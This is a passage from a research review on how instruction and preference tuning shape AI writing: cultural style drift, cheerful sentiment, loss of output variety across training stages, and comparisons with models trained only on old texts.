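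The influence can also run the other way. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote difficult emails to a boss in their own languages: one unaided, one from a direct AI draft and one from an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted apologies, hedges and polite forms per hundred words. The direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by 3.70, and the apologetic draft raised the Americans' by 4.90. Unsurprisingly, a draft in the participants' usual style changed the count by about half a point or less.

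People kept most of whichever draft they received, and AI text made up more than 85 per cent of the average email. Sakai and colleagues deliberately chose drafts with strongly contrasting styles, so the experiment shows how far people will follow a draft, not which style an assistant would normally offer. While the drafts were being prepared, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote more indirectly in response to Japanese prompts than to English ones. The default style therefore depends partly on the language of the request. The Indians in the earlier experiment wrote in English, so GPT-4o had no such cue.

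### Models speaking as Bangladeshis

Agarwal and colleagues did not measure whether the suggestions made writing more cheerful. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) compared the tone of models' answers with that of people in Bangladesh, where the main language, Bengali, is scarce in training data. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, played eight roles: a man, a woman, a supporter of each of the two main parties, a Muslim, a Hindu, a Christian and a Buddhist. The models and Bangladeshis who identified with each role answered the same questions, written by a sociologist, on subjects such as the 1971 war of independence, communal violence and women's rights.

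The researchers scored the answers with a dictionary that rates words from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). The models' answers averaged 5.99 and the people's averaged 5.60. The models used "freedom", "harmony" and "support" more often than people did, and "violence", "corruption" and "attacks" less often. A discussion of communal violence that avoids words like "violence" and "attacks" could leave out what happened.

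The paper does not state how many people took part. Its 2,080 rated answers work out to 260 from each model and 260 from people, or one human answer for each question and role. As few as eight people could have written all 260 human answers, and a few angry or cheerful respondents would noticeably change the average. The dictionary also misclassifies political language, counting "liberation" and "rights" as happy words, though a Bangladeshi may use both in an account of a massacre.

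One published example shows the softening more clearly than the averages do. Asked who had declared Bangladesh's independence in 1971, a supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party accused the rival Awami League of distorting history and named the army officer Ziaur Rahman as the true proclaimer. GPT-5, in the same role, instead shared the credit, saying that no one should monopolise the title "Father of the Nation" and that independence was the work of millions. GPT-5 did not always soften its answers, though. In the role of an Awami League supporter, it was about as partisan as the real one.

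*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) is an older study with a far larger human sample. It compares more than 200,000 stories by GPT-3.5 with about 270,000 by Reddit users, written for nearly identical prompts. GPT-3.5 described its protagonists in more positive words and made them more powerful but less active. The model is long out of date, but the comparison avoids the main weakness of the Bangladeshi study and shows a difference in the same direction.

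### The dispute over measuring culture

Nearly all of these studies treat a country as a culture. In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) argues that this is a mistake. The title refers to softmax, the function that converts a model's raw scores for possible outputs into probabilities and boosts the most likely ones. Mwesigwa thinks models do the same to culture by favouring common expressions over rare ones, but mainly criticises how researchers measure the resulting loss of variety.

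Many studies of culture rely on the World Values Survey or on the work of Geert Hofstede, who described culture as a "collective programming of the mind" and ranked countries on traits such as individualism. Mwesigwa objects that these schemes treat culture as fixed, when people continually remake it in dealing with each other, and that a dataset built on them can itself stereotype the people it describes. Mwesigwa argues that researchers should start by asking "when is culture?" rather than "what is culture?", meaning in which situations and relationships a practice matters. Following the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, Mwesigwa also argues that people could not communicate across cultures without universals, which people everywhere share, and that the task is to relate these to local particulars.

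The objection applies to the writing experiment, whose four tasks come from Hofstede's "Cultural Onion", a model with symbols on the outside and values at the core. Agarwal and colleagues describe pizza, sushi and Christmas as Western suggestions, but sushi is Japanese, pizza is popular in India, and one in eight of the unaided Indian participants chose to write about Christmas. GPT-4o's defaults look more like the tastes of a well-off American city than those of "the West" as a whole. Bhatt and colleagues also took most of their story topics from Hofstede, the World Values Survey and a theory of moral values. When Rettberg and Wigers judge the Norwegian stories against Askeladden, they treat one body of folk tales as representative of Norwegian storytelling, which also includes crime novels.

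Mwesigwa offers no alternative measure, and cites Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that models push people towards Western norms, although that study's tasks depend on Hofstede. A study that asked "when" might have the same person describe Diwali to a cousin and then to a foreign colleague. Sweets and family gatherings might sum up the festival well for the colleague but be strange to explain to the cousin. If the model made the same suggestions in both cases, it would be treating every reader as a foreigner.

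## Experiments comparing models before and after tuning

Most of the studies of captions, stories and essays tested finished assistants, so they cannot show whether a model's writing was already cheerful or repetitive before tuning. Other researchers have given the same task to a base model and to an assistant built from it, or to versions saved at successive stages of training. Their tasks are mainly reviews, poems, stories and opinion questions, and hardly any are about the past.

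### Book reviews

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) ran the experiment most relevant to sweetening, in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*. They chose 742 books from Goodreads, a book-review website, and took ten reviews of 300 to 700 words for each book. They had five models write up to ten reviews of every book, using the prompt "Write a personalized review of the book titled" followed by the title. A sentiment program labelled each review 1 for positive or 0 for negative, and the researchers averaged the labels for each book.

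Three of the models belong to one family. Llama 2 is a base model from Meta, and Llama-2-chat is the assistant Meta built from it with preference tuning. Vicuna is another assistant built from Llama 2, but its developers trained it only on example conversations, without preference tuning. The table shows the share of books whose average label was above 0.95.

| Who wrote the reviews | Books with an average above 0.95 (%) |
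|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 (base model) | 5.9 |
| Vicuna (example conversations only) | 44.7 |
| Llama-2-chat (preference tuning) | 82.1 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100 |

Because each label is either 0 or 1, ten reviews average above 0.95 only if all ten are positive. This was true of one book in 36 on Goodreads, whereas GPT-4's reviews were all positive for all 742 books.

The cut-off makes the change look bigger than it is for individual reviews. If every book were equally popular and each review had a 70 per cent chance of being positive, 2.8 per cent of books would get ten positive reviews out of ten. The same calculation in reverse gives a chance per review of about 75 per cent for Llama 2, 92 per cent for Vicuna and 98 per cent for Llama-2-chat. Books are not equally popular, so the true averages must be somewhat lower. On these figures, tuning still cut bad reviews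 from about one in four to one in fifty.

Some of this may be a change in clarity more than in opinion. The sentiment program mislabels about 9 per cent of the sentences in a standard test. It may well give a 0 to a reader who enjoyed a novel but complained about the ending, a risk that does not arise when an assistant praises a book without reservations.

Training Vicuna on example conversations alone produced about half of the total rise from 5.9 to 82.1 per cent, so preference tuning may not be the only cause. However, the examples were conversations that people had had with ChatGPT, so Vicuna may have copied a cheerfulness that ChatGPT had acquired from preference tuning. Wu and colleagues conclude that preference tuning reduces variety the most. Their figures fit that conclusion, but Llama-2-chat and Vicuna also learned from different examples, which could explain some of the difference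 between them.

Meta tuned Llama-2-chat for both helpfulness and safety, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Safety tuning might contribute if a model that has learned not to insult people becomes reluctant to criticise an author, though it is not the obvious cause, because a negative review of a novel harms nobody.

The researchers also sorted the reviews by topic. Llama-2-chat covered fewer topics per book than people did, and it seldom covered a group of topics with keywords such as "rob" and "kill". Reviewing a crime novel while hardly mentioning the crime would be close to sanitisation. Wu and colleagues think preference tuning is the likely cause. But this analysis compared Llama-2-chat with people, so it does not show whether the base model wrote about killing more often.

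They do not regard all narrowing as a fault. In a second task, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet solved programming problems with a smaller range of algorithms than human programmers used, but the models' solutions were correct more than twice as often.

### The stages at which variety falls

Before Wu and colleagues measured tuning's effect on tone, researchers had already found that it reduces variety. An early and much-cited 2024 paper by Robert Kirk and colleagues tested preference tuning by reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that Kirk and colleagues found a tuned model's answers were more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. The similarity across prompts is closer to Schickel's complaint about Disney.

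Preference tuning has a measurable effect of its own, though it may be modest. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested five pairs of small models. In most pairs, one model had received instruction tuning and the other had received preference tuning as well. The researchers had each model simulate 150 people, and asked each simulated person twice what colour they associated with each of 199 words. If the simulated people differ, each one's two answers should be closer to each other than to everyone else's. Real people scored 15.82 on a measure of this difference. All the models scored well below that, and preference tuning lowered their scores by about 0.5 on average.

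In a second task, models judged which of two things was more like a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Preference tuning again reduced the variety of their judgments, although models built on Google's Gemma were a partial exception in both tasks. People differ more in how they think about politicians than about animals, but the models mostly did not reproduce this. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers pay special attention to political subjects when they tune a model. If so, this mismatch would be an effect of safety tuning or something close to it, but they did not test this.

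The most detailed breakdown by stage is in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which used Olmo 3, an open family of models with published intermediate versions. Two Olmo 3 assistants were trained from the same base model: Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The RL-Zero models skipped instruction and preference tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. The researchers tested 13 versions on 15 kinds of task, collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

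| Model | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Think's loss of variety, the largest in the study, came almost entirely in instruction tuning, when it learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Instruct started from this narrowed version of Think and trained on examples from a wider set of sources. This restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety, although preference tuning then removed much of it again. Safety tuning is not needed to explain either result. But the researchers did not study safety examples separately, and the two models that wrote Think's examples were themselves finished assistants.

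RL-Zero shows that a model can keep most of its variety through reinforcement learning, but it was a much worse assistant. On a set of school mathematics problems, its versions solved between 50 and 61 per cent at the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think. Its short stories were about as varied as the base model's, but an AI judge liked them no better. The judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

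Those better stories were also more formulaic. Think's stories used a greater variety of word sequences than the base model's, but they were much more similar to one another in meaning. A reader who checks for repeated phrases could therefore conclude that a model is inventive when it is telling much the same story each time.

The loss of variety was especially large for questions about contested values, at 78 per cent for Think. When a program checked the answers to these questions for contradictions, Think's still contradicted one another on balance, but Instruct's no longer did. Instruct's answers had apparently converged in content as well as wording. The study does not identify which views disappeared, so it cannot show whether those that remained were the pleasant ones.

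Other studies found the main loss of variety at different stages. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of poems written by successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The base model scored 45.4 out of a possible 100 per cent. The score fell to 20.8 per cent after instruction tuning and 10.8 per cent after preference tuning, so the larger drop came with instruction tuning.

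Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, blames preference tuning instead. The study measures the share of questions to which a model gives essentially the same answer ten times out of ten. For one family built on the Mistral base model, the share was zero before tuning, 1.5 per cent after instruction tuning and 4.0 per cent after preference tuning. For Qwen3-14B, it was 1.0 per cent in the base model and 28.5 per cent in the assistant. But it was only 0.5 per cent in a small version of Tulu 3, although the larger version had lost three-quarters of its variety on poems.

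The results for Tulu 3 are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Liu counted only complete repetition, and used questions about common misconceptions, for which a user should want ten identical correct answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the average distance between poems, which can shrink a lot before any two are the same. The method of grouping answers also matters. On a larger set of questions, Liu found complete repetition for 40 per cent of them when the program compared wording and 79 per cent when it compared embeddings.

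*PRISM*, a paper from October 2026, still describes tuned models as narrowing to a small set of familiar answers. It also gives developers a reason to care about this, apart from any concern for culture. Reinforcement learning improves a model by comparing its attempts, so the model has little to learn from if they are all alike.

### Raters' preference for typical text

Preference tuning could narrow a model's answers because raters like familiar writing. Zhang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and used two base models to calculate how probable each answer's wording was. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimated weight of this preference was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other,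 where zero would mean no preference for probable wording.

To show what follows from this, the researchers add a term to the standard reward formula. They assume that raters reward an answer for its real quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability in the starting model. Among answers of equal quality, the ideal tuned model then follows this rule:

**tuned probability ∝ starting probability^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β**

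β is again the setting that keeps the tuned model close to the starting one. Suppose the starting model explains an event in one way 60 per cent of the time and in another, equally good way 40 per cent of the time. If γ is 2, the more common explanation rises to 69 per cent (0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²)). If γ is 5, it rises to 88 per cent. Its share grows because it was already more common, even if raters don't think it is better.

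The argument has two weak points. First, answers that are more probable under a base model may also be clearer or better organised, even when their correctness scores are equal, so raters may partly have been rewarding good writing. Second, the researchers estimated the weight from the average probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The estimate of 0.57 therefore supports the direction of the effect but cannot be put directly into the formula to predict its size.

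Preferring typical text is also different from preferring pleasant text. If most of what people have written about Liverpool's Georgian merchants mentions the slave trade, a preference for typical text will make a tuned model mention it more reliably, but if most of it comes from tourist brochures, the model's account will become more like the brochures. The theory therefore predicts that tuning narrows accounts towards what was already common, and sanitises them only on subjects where the training text is sanitised. It does not explain why Llama-2-chat praised nearly every book when the base model had given many of them mixed reviews. That would also require raters or the writers of example answers to prefer praise.

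None of these studies provides direct evidence that raters prefer softened accounts of the past. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) does offer evidence about cases where tastes differ, based on 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models matched people's ratings less well where individual tastes diverged, even when the answers were of comparable quality overall. A reward model might therefore favour either a frank or a gentle account of a war even if raters were evenly split between them.

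Jiang and colleagues studied models' answers to 26,000 real requests that have many possible good answers. They found that each model repeats itself, but their main finding is that different models also give strikingly similar answers. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that models from different companies sometimes used identical phrases. A user who is dissatisfied with one assistant's account may therefore get much the same from another.

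The companies' safety rules differ but overlap, so they could make finished models similar. Training data could also do this, because the companies draw on much of the same web text and some train on the output of other companies' models. Similarity between finished models therefore cannot show whether safety tuning is the cause.

### One long answer in place of several short ones

The strongest counterargument is that tuned models still provide the information but put more of it into each answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the apparent loss of variety comes from dropping bad answers and combining good ones.

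One example on Lake and colleagues' poster is the question of which medicine to take for a cold. The base model gives five very different answers. The first recommends common painkillers, the second recommends a hot bath, fluids and rest, the third is a fragment of computer data listing doses, the fourth is a dull passage on how drugs are classified, and the fifth warns against antibiotics. The tuned model gives one long answer that covers painkillers, fluids and rest, explains that antibiotics will not help, and leaves out the computer data. Its answers would be similar if someone asked ten times, but a single one would be more informative than any of the base model's five.

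Measured variety between answers can fall even when each answer covers more. Suppose there are four good explanations for Liverpool's growth in the eighteenth century: its docks, the slave trade, trade in other goods, and its canal links to inland towns. A base model writes four answers, each giving a different explanation, so their overlap is zero. A tuned model also writes four answers, each giving three of the explanations and leaving out a different one. Any two of these answers share two of the four explanations they mention between them, an overlap of 0.5. Variety between answers has halved, but each reader now gets three explanations instead of one, and all four still appear across the answers.

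However, the measure does not distinguish this harmless case from a harmful one once the answers become identical. The overlap is 1 if all four answers contain all four explanations, but also if all four contain the docks, the goods and the canals and never the slave trade. Researchers have to check the content of the answers to know whether the model has combined the explanations or sanitised them.

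Lake and colleagues compared Llama 2 with Llama-2-chat, in smaller versions than those in the book review experiment, on 434 contested questions and 50 open-ended ones from internet forums. On the contested questions, the overlap in vocabulary between answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36 with tuning, and the answers became about eleven times longer. GPT-4's average rating of their helpfulness rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5. The researchers then used the forum questions to look for content in the base model's answers that was missing from the tuned model's. GPT-4 usually rated base answers with a lot of this content as unhelpful. The helpful base answers mostly made the same points as the tuned model's.

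The models' positions also changed. On the contested questions, most of the base model's answers amounted to "yes" or "no". Many more of the tuned model's answers presented both sides, and it did so more consistently. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines "distributional pluralism" as a model's answers varying as a population's views do, and "Overton pluralism" as a single answer covering the range of reasonable views. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning trades some distributional pluralism for more Overton pluralism.

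They also found that much of the change can be produced without tuning. When they placed three sample questions and answers before each request, the untuned Llama 2 began to write like an assistant. On the forum questions, its answers' overlap rose from 0.11 to 0.24, compared with 0.34 for the tuned model. With better-chosen samples and hints about the vocabulary, its answers were as close to the tuned model's as the tuned model's were to each other. On this evidence, tuning mostly selects one kind of answer that the base model could already give. If so, the base model would have learned a soft account of Liverpool from its training text, and tuning would have made that account the usual one.

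The reply has limits when the subject is history. GPT-4, itself a tuned assistant, decided which missing content was unhelpful. A base model might produce an angry post about the merchants who profited from the slave trade. If GPT-4 rated the post as unhelpful because of its anger, losing the facts in it would count for little. The test is convincing for fragments of computer data but less so for the harsh material that critics worry about.

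Presenting both sides also does not always improve an answer. One of the contested questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and a balanced answer to that would be a poor one. Ortu and colleagues counted it as an error when models treated a documented atrocity and its denial as equally valid. Tuning that moves answers from "yes" or "no" to "both" could improve an account of why Parliament abolished the slave trade but worsen an account of whether a massacre took place.

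Long answers may also cover less than they appear to. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented the viewpoints of 1,208 Americans. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every viewpoint was represented. These scores are evidence against the idea that a single answer from a tuned model contains nearly everything worth knowing. They do not show that tuning removed the missing viewpoints, since a base model's single answers might score even lower.

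*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tried to separate the two losses at issue in this dispute in Olmo 3, the removal of wrong answers and the loss of variety among correct ones. For six kinds of task with checkable answers, the researchers measured variety first among all the answers, then among only the correct ones. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 per cent of the loss remained when they ignored wrong answers, so tuning had mostly removed errors. In mathematics, 57 to 64 per cent remained, and on tasks with exact formatting instructions, 83 per cent remained. The results therefore support both sides, to a degree that depends on the task. Nobody can repeat the calculation directly for accounts of the partition of India, because no program can mark them as correct.

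### Prompts and settings that restore variety

If tuned models retain the variety of their base models, users may be able to recover it. The easiest setting to change is temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words. Wu and colleagues raised it for the book reviews, with little success. At a temperature of 1.5 with no other limit on word choice, only about half of Llama-2-chat's reviews were coherent enough to use. They also tried starting at a very high temperature and lowering it over the first 50 tokens, but this did not close the gap with human-written reviews either.

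Asking Llama-2-chat to write as one of ten named people worked better, cutting the share of books with only positive reviews from 82.1 to 58.1 per cent. The lower figure is still about twenty times the share for Goodreads users. The same request cut GPT-4's share only from 100 to 97.6 per cent.

Murthy and colleagues gave their models invented identities, with a race, gender, home town, age and job. The models' answers varied less with these identities than with an unrelated or scrambled sentence from Wikipedia placed before the question. A scrambled sentence makes answers differ without giving the model another point of view, so a remedy that increases variety does not necessarily add a new perspective.

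Zhang and colleagues had more success with a method they call verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability, and can also ask for unlikely ones. They reason that a model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical joke, but will give a typical range if asked for several jokes with their probabilities.

In their example, a model asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" wrote three times about a woman called Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote one story about an email from an old friend who had moved to Patagonia, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapsed at his turntables. The tuned version of Tulu 3 wrote poems with about two-thirds of the base model's variety when prompted this way, compared with less than a quarter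 when asked directly.

Asking for probabilities may add little to the benefit of asking for several answers. In the researchers' own test, human judges rated how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4. Direct requests scored 1.83, asking for five jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking a model for all the answers it could think of, or slightly worse. For stories and poems, though, asking for a list helped much less than verbalized sampling did.

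Restoring the base model's variety would solve only part of the problem for places and cultures. When Zhang and colleagues asked models directly to name an American state, the models kept answering California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the models named more states and gave them probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. A traveller who asked for cities in this way might hear of more places than Paris and London, but still in proportion to how much people write about them, so rich, well-documented countries would keep their advantage.

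The method did not make the models less safe or less accurate in the researchers' tests. This suggests that a model can keep its safety training and still give more varied answers, at least for jokes, stories and simple lists. None of these studies tested it on accounts of the past, where the extra answers might include revisionist ones.

### Safety tuning on its own

None of these experiments isolates safety tuning, because they compare whole stages of training or whole models. Safety examples can be part of instruction tuning, preference tuning or both, so the conflicting findings about which stage removes the most variety do not show where safety examples have their effect.

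Zephyr, the Mistral-based family in Liu's comparison, provides a partial test because its developers state in the model's documentation that they did not align it for safety during preference tuning. Its share of fully repeated answers still rose from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent at that stage. The rise is small, and the questions have little to do with history, but the result indicates that preference tuning can narrow a model's answers without safety data. It does not show how much more the answers would have narrowed with safety data.

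These experiments also don't compare accounts of history or descriptions of places before and after tuning. The closest experiment on culture is Zahraei and colleagues' comparison of the training stages of another Olmo model, but answering its survey questions is quite different from describing a festival or a war.

Much of the missing comparison would take few resources to run. Researchers could give Ortu and colleagues' 5,500 requests about contested events to each published version of Olmo 3, placing a few sample answers before each request so that the base model responds in the expected way. If the share of softened answers jumped after one training stage, they could repeat that stage without its safety examples and see whether the jump disappeared.

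## Models trained on old texts as a comparison

Researchers can also find out what assistants leave out by comparing them with models that contain almost nothing modern. Several research groups have recently trained such models, using only old books, newspapers and official papers. Some of these groups argue that their models preserve a past that safety tuning would hide.

Describing the past is a different task from writing as someone from the past would. An assistant may report accurately that geography books of 1910 made sweeping claims about race. To write a page of such a book, it has to make those claims itself, confidently and without the apology a modern author would add. Checks of factual accuracy test only the description. An assistant that can't write in a period voice hasn't necessarily sanitised anything, since it may still give the facts when asked. But a novelist or student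 who wants to hear how Victorians thought may get modern opinions in old-fashioned language, which Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, compare to costume drama.

### Imitating the prose of 1914

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether prompts or extra training could make a modern model write like an author of 1905 to 1914. They gave GPT-4o a paragraph from a book from those years, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. Some prompts contained one example of period prose and others contained twenty. A smaller model, which they had trained to date American prose, then estimated when each continuation was written.

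The estimated dates for genuine passages peaked in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first. The distance between the two sets, where 0 means they are identical, was 0.310 for GPT-4o with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. GPT-1914, a small model that the researchers trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, had a distance of 0.006 from the genuine passages, but its prose was less coherent.

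Fine-tuning worked much better, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.002 after further training on about 2,000 period passages. But a program that only guesses dates may rely on superficial features of style, so the researchers also set a test for human experts. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which writers then often blamed on a fungus. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on about 200 of these at a time and had it answer questions based on the rest.

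Three experts judged 80 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers plausible for 1914, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-4o and 48 per cent for the ordinary GPT-4o mini. They found the task difficult, partly because it raised questions such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" In a second test, other experts tried to pick out the genuine passage when it was shown beside one answer from each model. They succeeded 56 per cent of the time and chose the fine-tuned model's answer instead 30 per cent of the time. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that a reliable imitation may require a model trained on period prose from the start.

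The experiment does not show whether safety tuning was the obstacle. GPT-4o mini had already been tuned as an assistant, and further training on about 200 passages, costing $29.50, made it much more convincing, so the earlier tuning had not destroyed its ability to write this way. But the extra training could have taught it the period's style, weakened its safety tuning, or both. Some failures look like an assistant's habits. In up to 20 per cent of the answers, a model stepped out of its role with a disclaimer, for example that something was not yet known in 1914. Instruction tuning could explain this as easily as safety tuning.

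Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present a larger test in *Chronologic*, with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. They point out that a request for a "Victorian" view produces stilted references to propriety, although people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do now. Their questions therefore specify a context, often a particular kind of author. For one question, a model must say how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, answering as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would. A British government commission had credited Macaulay in 1882, but Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, well before Macaulay's famous memorandum. A model that gave the commission's answer for every author of the period would simplify the past, even if it sounded authentic.

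No model was fully persuasive. Commercial models did best when they wrote freely, and reasoning models could usually recognise their own weak answers. Similarly, the models in *TALES* knew more about India than their stories showed.

### Models with almost no modern text

Grigorian and Yaghoobian's TimeCapsule is a small model trained on mostly British publications. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which is about six times larger. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three very small models on Polish texts, mostly issues of periodicals.

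| Model | Language and period | Size of collection | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | English, 1800–1875 | 16 billion words | Parliamentary and legal papers (37% of documents) |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens | Books from Harvard Library (98% of tokens) |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | 3.1 billion words | Jagiellonian Digital Library (79% of text) |

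Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones five to one in TimeCapsule's training texts, and India appears more often than any European country except England and France. To see what the model had learned from these texts, Grigorian and Yaghoobian plotted fifty terms connected with civilisation and empire, placing terms with similar internal representations close together. "Progress" fell near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". In BERT, a modern model, it fell near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

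They use this contrast to argue that modern safety training would hide the link between progress and empire. But BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, has no safety tuning, so the difference between the two plots must come from the texts or the design of the models. It shows that people now write about progress differently, which would make a modern model's portrayal of Victorians sound wrong even without safety tuning.

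Kocur's models reproduce antisemitism. When prompted in Polish with the words "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model continued with a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure in the press of the period. The largest model wrote in the style of a population study and invented the numbers, comparing 700,000 foreign Jews with 82,000 in the whole province.

That prompt names the subject, so Kocur also tried 2,577 openings that mentioned no group. The largest model's continuations referred to a national, ethnic or religious group 320 times. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If the rest are similar, roughly 1 per cent of all the continuations contain prejudice against a group, though the sample is so small that the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Most of what an unsanitised model writes may therefore be unremarkable,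 like the birth notice that followed a neutral opening about news from Warsaw.

Five modern language models also judged a slightly different set of these passages, and the rates of prejudice they found differed by a factor of 6.3. A study that uses an AI judge to decide how harsh or gentle an account of the past is may therefore get results that depend on which model it uses.

Period models are poor sources of facts. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about events before their cut-off dates, and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some further information. The best version of TypewriterLM answered correctly for 6.2 per cent of events, and TimeCapsule for none.

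These models are also not entirely free of later text. TypewriterLM had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because some library records date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may also have leaked in, and that these are harder to detect than a misplaced date.

### Prejudice as evidence and as a hazard

Grigorian and Yaghoobian call their refusal to correct the model "archival honesty". They argue that a model trained to decline racist or imperialist text is useless for studying the history of racism and empire, and that removing their model's bias would falsify the record. Kocur similarly writes that suppressing the models' prejudice would make them less valuable for historical research.

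The argument is sound for a research tool, though historians already have the original documents. Unlike the documents, a model can answer questions nobody asked at the time, but its answers are extrapolations from the texts, not testimony. Grigorian and Yaghoobian accept this and do not propose that everyday assistants work the same way.

The other makers also don't want to offer raw output to everyone. Kocur advises against any public chatbot without a filter and a clear explanation of what it is, because a documented file for researchers is less risky than a program that might produce antisemitic sentences for an unprepared user. Luo and colleagues expect TypewriterLM to generate text that is offensive by modern standards, and think such models could pose risks to society as they become more capable, so they plan to include safety warnings and guardrails in future public releases. At least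 for public use, people with a professional interest in unsanitised text accept much the same trade-off as the developers of assistants.

Using a model trained on old texts may correct a rosy view of the past. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, studied the common belief that people used to be more moral. They randomly assigned 240 participants to talk either to talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, or to GPT-5.5. Participants also predicted whether their model would call various morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Those assigned to talkie came away with a weaker belief that morals have declined.

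The experiment provides the kind of evidence about audiences that Wallace lacked for Disney's parks. However, the participants with GPT-5.5 were predicting a modern model's judgements rather than hearing its account of 1930. The experiment therefore does not show that people would keep the rosy view after hearing an assistant's account of history.

### Separating old text from safety tuning

TimeCapsule and ChatGPT differ in training text, size and tuning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Kocur avoided part of this problem by comparing the Polish models only with modern base models, reasoning that an assistant's alignment would confuse the result.

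*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model trained on 260 billion tokens of old text, and its "modern twin", trained on web pages. The two models have the same design and were trained with the same amount of computation. Both are base models, so safety tuning cannot explain any difference between them.

*Chronologic* includes both. For questions that require a short passage in a particular author's manner, it checks whether each model gives a genuine period answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The old-text model succeeded 24.9 per cent of the time and its twin 13.6 per cent. With three to seven wrong answers per question, guessing would succeed roughly 12 to 25 per cent of the time, so neither score is good. But the choice of training text alone made a large difference. An assistant would therefore probably have some difficulty speaking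 as someone from the past even without safety tuning.

The conversational version of talkie scored 23.8 per cent, almost the same as its base model. This is weak evidence about the effects of safety tuning, because Levine and colleagues meant the later training to teach talkie to follow instructions and hold a conversation. They first trained it on examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred.

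An earlier, smaller version of talkie came out of this process "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists of web journalism. Its base model was trained on text from before 1931, but it had learned a modern assistant's format from that assistant's preferences. This is a small but clear case of later training imposing a house style, as Schickel accused Disney of doing, and it does not involve safety. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that AI feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic.

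Even the twin models differ in more than the age of their texts, because scanned books and newspapers cover different subjects from web pages and contain many transcription errors. Yakura and colleagues concede that no available model differs from a period model only in its cut-off date.

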